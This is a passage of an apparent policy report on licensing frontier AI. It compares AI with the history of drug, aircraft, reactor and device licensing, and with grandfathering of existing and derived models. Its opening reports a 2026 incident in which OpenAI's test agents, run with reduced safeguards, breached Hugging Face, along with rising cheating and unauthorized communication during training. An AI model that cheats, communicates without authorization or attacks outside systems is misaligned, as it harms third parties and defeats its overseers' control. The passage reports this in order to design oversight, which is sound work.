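A license tied to public release would not have covered this breach, which arose from OpenAI's own tests. The Romney bill had this gap because it defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. GPT-5.6 was already on the market by the time of the breach, so OpenAI might have held a license for it. But that license would have helped only if its conditions also applied to the company's tests, in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do.

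Aircraft and drug law don't leave such a gap. To fly a prototype, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate, which can limit where the aircraft flies and who is on board. To test an unapproved drug on people, a drug company needs an exemption from the FDA. An AI developer could similarly need permission to test a dangerous model without its usual safeguards, with conditions on isolation and monitoring.

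The licensing agency would also have had to know that something was wrong. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, a week after the worst of the attack. By then a suspension could only have prevented another attack. To act in time, the agency would have needed a report in late May or an inspector who could read the test records.

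License conditions might therefore have done more than the power to suspend the license. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning as they worked, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI made both judgments after it knew what had happened, so they may be too optimistic. Still, a regulator could reasonably have required the monitoring, since OpenAI was using it elsewhere.

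A license for training runs could have allowed the earliest halt. When OpenAI later reviewed a run that contributed to the internal model, it found that cheating and unauthorized communication had increased as training went on. An agency that saw those figures in May could have stopped the run before the July tests. A developer license would have covered more of what went wrong, including the decision to resume testing and the failure to pass warnings to the people in charge, and it would have applied regardless of which model had done what.

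### Combining licenses

OpenAI responded at all four levels. It locked away the internal model's weights, delayed training runs, strengthened the isolation of its research computers and changed its rules on who can stop a run. A regulator that could license only one of these levels would have had to address the other three through that license's conditions.

The most workable combination is probably a license for the developer, with a separate entry for each major training run and model, including those in internal use. Officials could then suspend a single entry, as the FAA can ground one type of aircraft without closing an airline. The developer would update the entry after a significant change, and the law would apply whether or not the change counted as a new model. Data centers could simply report their largest customers, which would help officials find a developer that had never applied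 for a license.

Congress would still have to decide how to combine the triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover companies that meet either a compute test or a spending test, or only those that meet both. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers also add financial tests to a compute threshold.

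Anthropic's test would exempt a startup that trained one model above 10^26 operations but had little revenue and spent $300 million a year on research, however dangerous the model. It would also exempt a company that spent $2 billion a year on many efficient models, all below the compute threshold. A law that required a company to meet only one of the two thresholds, compute or financial, would cover both companies, but it would also regulate some that pose little danger.

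Each additional license also requires another application, which can cause delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has offered a combined construction and operating license since 1989, partly because a company could spend billions building a reactor and then fail to get permission to run it. An AI developer with a training license would face the same risk if it needed a separate license for release. Officials could reduce this risk by stating the release requirements early, but only if they knew which tests to demand.

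The agency would need enough experts to follow several developers, their training runs and their models at once. The Romney bill would have let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, in addition to ordinary staff and employees borrowed from other agencies. A combined license would also give one agency authority over everything a developer does, so officials who disliked a company would have more ways to punish it. Congress could limit this risk by requiring officials to name the training run or model at fault, and to show why a narrower suspension would not be enough before stopping the whole company.

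## How licensing began for drugs, aircraft and reactors

Disasters explain the origins of licensing well for drugs, partly for aircraft and hardly at all for reactors. People who expect Congress to license frontier AI only after a disaster usually point to history. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) called it "commonplace" for scholars to say that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. The main rival explanation, capture theory, holds that regulation comes about because it suits the regulated companies.

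| Law | What Congress did | Disaster behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Licensed makers of vaccines and antitoxins | Contaminated products that killed children |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Licensed pilots and aircraft | No single one |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Required an application for each new drug | Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Moved aviation to a new agency | A crash that killed a senator, among other causes |
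| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Reserved reactors for the government | No reactor accident |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Let companies run reactors under license | No commercial accident |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Put civil and military airspace under one agency | Mid-air collisions |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Required officials to approve each new drug | Thalidomide |

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

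In 1937 an American company could sell a new drug without checking whether it was poisonous. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, explained that the FDA could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if the drug met its own standard of strength and had an accurate label. Cavers was a law professor who had helped draft a bill to change this.

Sulfanilamide cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. A few simple animal tests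 or a search of the medical journals would have revealed that diethylene glycol was poisonous.

The first shipments went out in early September. On October 11 the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, and three days later a New York doctor alerted the FDA. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

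Massengill had already begun asking for the product back. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* says the company sent about 1,100 telegrams on October 15 that did not mention the elixir was toxic. The FDA insisted on a second message warning that the elixir could be dangerous to life, and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They checked 20,000 sales slips at one business. They tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom gave them the information they needed only after the Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle with an ounce left in it on a patient's grave.

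Massengill had made and distributed 240 gallons. The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint, nearly 98% of it. Patients had drunk the other 47 pints, which killed more than 100 of them.

The FDA had a weak legal basis for halting the product, which had never needed a license. It made 25 seizures, all for misbranding, arguing that "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, called the charge "technical and trivial". The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on a similarly ill-suited rule.

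A better power to halt sales would have helped only after people began to die. Cavers pointed out that the reform bills before Congress since 1933 would have let the FDA seize the elixir for being dangerous, whatever its name. But he thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened anyway, because none of those bills would have stopped the first shipment. The need to stop that shipment is probably the simplest argument for licensing. The argument was unusually strong in 1937 because a cheap, reliable test for the danger already existed, which is not true of most of the dangers people fear from AI.

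### From silence to approval

Congress had required federal licenses for one class of medicine 36 years before it required them for ordinary drugs. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. That autumn, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after receiving smallpox vaccine. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required companies that sold vaccines, antitoxins and similar products across state lines to hold a federal license, which officials could suspend or revoke.

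The reformers of 1933 planned to keep the FDA to its existing job of catching violations after the event. Cavers believed that licensing would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would never have passed it. He also doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of a comprehensive system. Opponents of AI licensing make much the same argument today, but Congress required drug applications before anyone had solved all those problems.

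After the elixir deaths, Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government found that they were "not unsafe". Congress chose a milder version. Under the 1938 act (text reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), a company had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the 60th day unless the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, objected. The Secretary could delay it until 180 days after filing. The Secretary could also refuse it, after offering a hearing, if the tests were inadequate or there was too little information to judge the drug's safety.

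Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug if officials said nothing, but any doubt they raised in time counted against the company. Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has a similar default. The 1938 act gave officials less power once a drug was on sale. Even in an emergency, they could suspend an application only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

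Accounts differ on how much the deaths helped get the law passed. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, says that public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers agreed that the deaths were directly responsible for the new-drug provision, but he thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. He also found that the public knew little about the bill, which apparently reached the front page of the New York Times only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. There is good evidence that the disaster led Congress to add a licensing requirement to the bill, but it is less clear that the bill would have failed otherwise.

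Thalidomide, a sedative, led to the next change. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. Each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. The drug was still not on the American market when doctors in Germany linked it to birth defects in late 1961. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

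The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, disputes the usual version of this story. It argues that the FDA learned about the birth defects when the public did, and that Merrell withdrew the drug voluntarily. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the license was useless. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market without knowing about the birth defects, because she only had to find the company's evidence inadequate and wait for better answers. The drawback is that the same delay would have kept a good drug from patients who needed it.

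The 1938 act also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research with little supervision. Merrell supplied more than two million thalidomide tablets to American doctors this way. At least 17 American children were born with defects linked to the drug. An AI license that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for models in testing.

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill in Congress, written largely to reduce prices. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, the original bill lacked support in the Senate. *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* says news reports about Kelsey's role increased public support for stronger regulation. In October 1962 Congress passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill without most of its measures on price competition.

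The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the rule that a drug application was approved automatically if officials did not act on it. Officials now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the drug could not go on sale until they approved it. Congress also tightened the rules for research and created an emergency power to suspend an approval. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, although the effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

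*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 requirements "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It mainly objects that they made animal testing the standard, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. The criticism is less convincing for 1938, since animal tests would have shown that the elixir was toxic. But it shows that a test that would have prevented one disaster can fail to prevent the next, which matters for AI because developers change their models so quickly.

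### Aircraft

Flying was dangerous in the 1920s, but no single crash led to the first federal licenses. *FAA History* records that President Wilson proposed licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft in 1919, but that Congress did not act.

In 1925, Congress let the Post Office hire private airlines to carry mail, which gave the airlines the prospect of a steady income and good reason to want passengers too. Many aviation leaders thought people would not trust air travel without federal regulation, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Their opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave regulation to the states. President Coolidge appointed a board to study the question, and it recommended federal safety rules.

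Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* says Congress acted at the urging of the aviation industry, whose leaders believed the airplane could not otherwise reach its full commercial potential. The Commerce Department began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

Capture theory explains this law better than the disaster story does, although the industry's interests mostly matched the public's. To attract nervous customers, an airline needed fewer crashes, including by its competitors. Fatal accidents still played a part, because they had made the public nervous.

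Later crashes mostly changed who ran the system. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department operated the navigation aids that pilots relied on and also investigated accidents, so it had to judge its own work. Copeland, the sponsor of the drug bill, led a Senate investigation that criticized the department. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved regulation to a new agency. It also limited competition between airlines, which gave them another reason to support it.

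In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958. That August Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, and gave it control of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. By then the federal government had been licensing pilots and aircraft for more than 30 years.

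### Reactors

Nuclear energy began as a secret military project. In August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly. Congress mainly wanted to keep control of weapons material and knowledge. No nuclear power stations existed yet, so the law was not meant to protect people living near them.

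By 1954 the government wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power, partly because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies own and operate reactors with a license, although the government still owned the fuel for another ten years. The first large American nuclear plant to supply the public with electricity, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start until December 1957.

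Congress required licenses for commercial reactors before one had harmed anybody. This is the best historical evidence that lawmakers can license a technology because of what they expect it to do. Congress did have a disaster in mind, however, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how destructive nuclear energy could be. Two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had also died after separate accidents in 1945 and 1946, and a Canadian research reactor was badly damaged in 1952.

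The politics of reactor licensing also differed from those of drug licensing. Power companies had strong reason to support the 1954 act, because without licensing they could not own a reactor. The 1938 drug act restricted companies that had been free to sell whatever they liked.

Reactor licensing started early, but that did not guarantee a strict regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as license it, and Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to much tougher requirements.

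### Disasters that produced no license

Historians who look back from a licensing law for its cause will tend to find a disaster, but they will miss the disasters that led to no such law. Campbell named several in 1937. Dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, had killed and blinded people. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage, and preparations containing radium had poisoned patients. These cases helped the FDA argue for reform but had not persuaded Congress to license drugs.

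The harm from those products was slower and more scattered. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed its victims within about two months, and investigators could trace every death to one company's product. This difference may explain why the Elixir deaths had so much more effect, although they also came when a drug bill was already well advanced.

Later disasters led to laws that did not require licensing. Motor vehicles were killing about 50,000 Americans a year when Congress introduced federal safety standards in 1966, but it let carmakers certify that their own vehicles met them. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress made American companies disclose the dangerous chemicals they held. California's AI law also requires disclosure.

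After one disaster, Congress moved away from licensing. In 1989 contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. Five years later, after heavy lobbying by supplement makers and their customers, Congress passed a law that lets companies sell most supplements without FDA approval.

A disaster probably makes licensing more likely, but these cases can't show by how much. To find out, researchers would need to start with a list of disasters, including the ones that changed nothing, and count how many led to licensing.

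### What AI has after 2026

AI has had no equivalent of the elixir deaths. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 had a clear culprit but killed nobody. Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, but the case concerned a companion chatbot, and the company contested its responsibility.

The breach had political effects even though no one died. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks two events did the most to build support for action in Congress. They were the hacking of Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill all humans.

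The November elections then gave Democrats large majorities. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. Wiblin more cautiously ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason people voted against Republicans. Neither measures support for licensing, and some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. But the public is paying more attention to AI than it paid to the drug bill in 1938.

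The opposition is also less widely spread. Cavers noted that food, drug and cosmetics companies were in so many places that every representative had some affected business at home. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so fewer members of Congress have a local developer to protect, though these companies can afford a great deal of lobbying.

The president is the larger obstacle. Roosevelt and Kennedy signed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but Trump rejects new AI regulation. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin, an advocate, guesses that winning those votes or changing Trump's mind would take another demonstration of AI's dangers at least as shocking as the last one. His guess fits the history of drug law.

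AI companies need public trust less than the airlines of 1926 did. An airline could not grow while people were afraid to fly, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, including many who tell pollsters that AI worries them. AI companies have asked for some federal rules, but they would have a stronger commercial reason to accept a license if distrust began to cost them money. Local votes against data centers might eventually have that effect.

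Private companies built frontier AI models and sold them freely, without the government monopoly that reactors began under. A license would therefore restrict something developers already do, as it did for drug makers. If Congress first passed a ban, such as the pause that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose, a license would instead let developers do what the law otherwise prohibited, and they would have the same reason to want licensing that power companies had in 1954.

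Congress might create a power to halt models before it creates a license. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" could win large majorities in both parties, but he does not list licensing among the measures that could pass soon. Drug law developed in a similar order. The 1906 act let officials seize mislabeled drugs three decades before companies had to file applications.

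After a severe disaster, he expects angrier voters and lawmakers who know less about AI, and he thinks they will rally around the message "ban superintelligence". A law passed in that mood might ban a technology without creating a way to license it. Congress took eight years to move from the government's nuclear monopoly of 1946 to the licenses of 1954.

Wiblin therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. The drug laws support this advice, because in both 1938 and 1962 Congress adapted a bill that it already had. They also suggest a risk that if a disaster strikes, whichever AI bill is furthest along will become law, even if its sponsors wrote it to solve a different problem. Kefauver wrote his bill to lower the price of medicine, and after thalidomide Congress turned it into a law on safety and effectiveness.

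## What happens to models already in use

Many frontier models would already be in use when a law requiring licenses for them took effect. Congress could exempt those models, give their developers a deadline to apply, or have an agency review them one by one. Lawyers use the term "grandfathering" for a full or temporary exemption of products already on the market. There are good reasons to grandfather products, since companies launched them lawfully, customers may depend on them, and a new agency cannot examine everything at once. But in other fields, products given exemptions that were meant to be short have often stayed on sale for decades.

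### Drugs

The 1938 drug act exempted drugs already on sale, as long as their labels kept the same claims about how to use them. In 1962, when Congress began to require proof of effectiveness, it exempted some older drugs whose composition and labeling stayed the same. Courts read both exemptions narrowly and made companies prove that their drugs qualified. FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011) concluded that very few drugs still qualified, because a change in dose, formulation or intended patients could end the exemption.

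Far more drugs stayed on the market because the FDA tolerated them. Between 1938 and 1962, once the agency had approved a drug, it let other companies sell "identical, related, or similar" drugs without separate approval. For a time it also took no action against newer copies of drugs that it had never approved. One of these was E-Ferol, a vitamin E injection that resembled a drug from before 1962. It was associated with adverse reactions in about 100 premature infants, 40 of whom died.

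After a House hearing on E-Ferol, the FDA compiled a list of 5,150 drugs on sale without approved applications, according to Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*. The largest group had 2,400 products, mostly drugs first sold before 1938, such as codeine and digitalis.

Congress required a review of the drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. The National Academy of Sciences began the work in April 1966. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, 180 specialists in 30 panels examined the companies' evidence, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. It had found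 about 1,050 ineffective, nearly a third of the total, and had yet to decide on 167.

The courts mostly supported the review. In 1972, after the American Public Health Association sued over the slow pace, a federal judge ordered the FDA to follow a timetable. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the FDA refuse hearings to companies that had no adequate evidence to present, which saved the agency from holding hundreds of hearings.

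Even so, the review is still unfinished. A drug can stay on sale while its case is open, so a company gains by requesting a hearing and waiting. One maker of hormone pills for menopause requested a hearing in 2003 and withdrew the request in August 2025. In May 2026, more than 50 years after the case began, the FDA ruled that such pills lacked evidence of effectiveness, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). The ruling was due to take effect in June, but the title of an August notice listed in ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026) refers to a second extension. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page lists five other open proceedings.

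Deadlines have worked better when the FDA adapted them to patients' needs. In 1997 it told makers of levothyroxine pills, a thyroid treatment, to get approval within three years, and later allowed a fourth. It let them keep selling in the meantime because patients had no adequate substitute. The FDA also gives companies a reason to apply early. When one company gets approval for a drug that others sell without it, those competitors normally have about a year before the agency acts against them, so the first company may then have the market to itself for a while.

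But the 2011 guide estimated that perhaps several thousand drug products were still on sale illegally. The FDA lacked the staff to pursue them all, so it started with the most dangerous. Its program also depended on political support. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a notice against the program in November 2020, and the FDA had to reinstate it the next year, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Reinstates Unapproved New Drug Initiative* (2021).

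### Medical devices

When Congress began requiring approval for high-risk medical devices in 1976, it let companies keep selling existing types until the FDA called for applications. It also let companies sell a new device without full approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Otherwise, the makers of old devices would have had an unfair advantage over newcomers.

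In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on the comparison, against 1,200 for full approval. Congress expected the FDA to move high-risk devices to full approval over time. But in 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had used the comparison to clear 228 submissions for devices in the highest-risk class in the previous few years.

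The FDA can also clear a new device by comparing it with one that was itself cleared by comparison, so small differences can add up. DePuy, a unit of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal-on-metal artificial hip in 2010 after many patients needed further surgery. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's clearance back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, 40 years after the original law.

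### E-cigarettes

The FDA began regulating e-cigarettes in August 2016. The tobacco statute exempted only products on the market in February 2007, when hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States. Nearly every e-cigarette therefore needed authorization, but the FDA chose not to enforce the requirement at first. It gave companies two years to apply for products already on sale, and in 2017 it extended the deadline to 2022.

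Juul, launched in 2015, benefited from this policy. Between 2017 and 2019 the share of American high school students who had recently used an e-cigarette rose from 11.7% to 27.5%, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and a federal judge ordered an earlier deadline, which eventually fell in September 2020.

By then, companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products, and one company accounted for about 4.5 million of them. A different flavor, strength or bottle size could count as a separate product. The FDA rejected most of the applications within a year, but it took much longer to decide on some of the best-selling brands. It authorized Juul in July 2025, almost nine years after it took jurisdiction, and Juul had stayed on sale for nearly all of that time.

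### Chemicals and aircraft

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 existing chemicals could stay in use without a review. The EPA could restrict one of these only if it proved that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. By 2005 it had required companies to test fewer than 200 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

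Congress ordered a systematic review in 2016 and told the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. Each can take three years or more. At 20 every three years, the agency would need about 9,000 years to evaluate 62,000 chemicals. Most of them don't need a full evaluation, but a duty to review still means little without enough staff.

In aviation, an old approval can shape new products. A manufacturer that changes an approved design must ordinarily meet the safety standards in force when it applies for the change. But the FAA can accept older standards for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing used this exception for the 737 MAX, whose system for alerting pilots to faults did not fully meet the current rule. After two MAXs crashed, Congress set a deadline of December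 2022 for new airliners to meet that rule, then exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX as the deadline arrived.

### Existing models under the AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the EU's AI Act (Article 111(3), quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Newer models had to comply from the start. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission said developers would not have to retrain an old model if that was impossible or disproportionately difficult, as long as they disclosed and justified what they could not do.

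Article 111(3) postpones the developer's duties but does not mention the Commission's power to request a withdrawal. The Commission might therefore be able to act against a dangerous old model before the 2027 deadline, though the developer could object that it had not yet broken any duty.

The EU came closer to permanently exempting high-risk AI systems already in use. Its rules begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system already on the market by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change, according to *Article 111*, an online guide to the provision. A private company could therefore keep using an old hiring program indefinitely, and would have a reason not to improve it.

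### Existing models in the American bills

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has no clause exempting existing models. A large developer would have a year to register and to publish a safety framework covering every frontier model it has, old or new. The power to halt models would also cover existing ones.

The bill requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A developer could keep selling an older model without ever publishing a report on it. If it later released that model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, the change could count as a substantial modification and require a report.

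Other bills would implicitly exempt existing models. Under Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a model already on sale would apparently not need review until its developer substantially modified it. Senator Warner's first bill also ties its main duty to putting a model on the market.

| Law or bill | Model already on the market | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Must comply by August 2, 2027 if released before August 2, 2025 | Depends on who changes it and by how much |
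| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly exempt, except systems for public authorities from August 2030 | Covered after a significant design change |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered by the framework and the halt power, but needs no transparency report | Needs a transparency report if substantially modified |
| American AI Security Act | Apparently needs no review | Needs a review if substantially modified |

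A licensing law written the same way would leave officials with no license to suspend for the models people were already using. Congress could avoid this by giving existing models a provisional license that expired on a fixed date. Developers could keep operating while they applied, and officials could suspend the provisional license in an emergency. But if the agency missed its own deadline, Congress would have to decide whether the models should stay in use. Letting them stay would repeat the experience with drugs, and removing them would harm developers and customers because of the agency's delay. As a compromise, Congress could let the agency grant a short extension only if it explained, for each model, why it needed more time.

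If the license covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the agency would have a manageable number to review, far fewer than the 3,400 drugs the specialists examined. It could start with the most capable models and those whose developers planned to publish the weights. An exemption based only on age would be hard to justify, because developers probably tested older models less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

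### Whether old models will disappear on their own

Digitalis was still on the FDA's list of unapproved drugs in the 1980s, decades after its makers first sold it. AI models have much shorter commercial lives. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and replaced it in ChatGPT in April 2025, although API customers could still use it. If developers keep replacing models this quickly, most API models that a new law exempted would be retired within a few years, and Congress might reasonably decide not to spend an agency's time on them.

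Exempting existing models from licensing would give developers a reason to keep them in service longer. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed stricter standards on new coal plants than on existing ones, power companies kept many old plants running for decades. Users may also resist losing a familiar model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then quickly restored it for paying customers after they complained. A fixed expiry date for the exemption would deal with both problems.

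Published weights remain usable after newer models appear. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, so Article 111(3) gives the company until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. Neither that date nor an American licensing deadline would affect private copies. An old open model will become less dangerous relative to newer ones, but if it can help someone make a biological weapon, it will keep that ability.

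### New models built on old ones

Developers can make new models from an old one by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or training a different model on its answers. On the day DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. If a licensing law exempted models already in use, lawmakers would have to decide whether the exemption also covered models made from them.

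Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if the original and modified models were both on the market before August 2, 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither gets extra time. The deadline is less clear when somebody modifies an older model after that date. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore argue that a version released in 2026 also has until 2027 because it was built from a model released in early 2025.

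If another company makes the changes, the guidelines generally treat it as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, much as the chain of artificial hips grew. If each of four rounds used 30% of the original computation, the total would be 120%, but no round would count as creating a new model if officials compared each one separately with the original.

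The FRONTIER Act deals with derived models more directly, at least once officials have issued a halt order. Unless the order states otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by modifying the halted model's weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. It would apply to models trained in substantial part on the halted model's answers too, but only if they were developed after the order was served. The Secretary of Commerce could add earlier ones by name.

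These clauses cover many models, but an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A company that had downloaded the weights a year earlier and fine-tuned them on its own would probably not be bound, even though its model fitted the description in the order. The Secretary could send that company a separate order only if it counted as a frontier developer. The bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computation used in both the original training and any later fine-tuning, but it is less clear that a company that did only the fine-tuning has "trained" such a model. A small model trained on a large one's answers could easily fall below the threshold.

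Requiring a full application for every derived model would fail for a different reason. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them variants of others, and an agency that had to examine each one could end up like the FDA in 2020. Congress could instead exempt a derived model if tests showed that the changes had not added a dangerous capability or weakened a safeguard. The tests should compare each version with the last one that officials fully reviewed, so that a series of small changes could not escape review. If officials never reviewed the original, it should not be a basis for exempting models derived from it.
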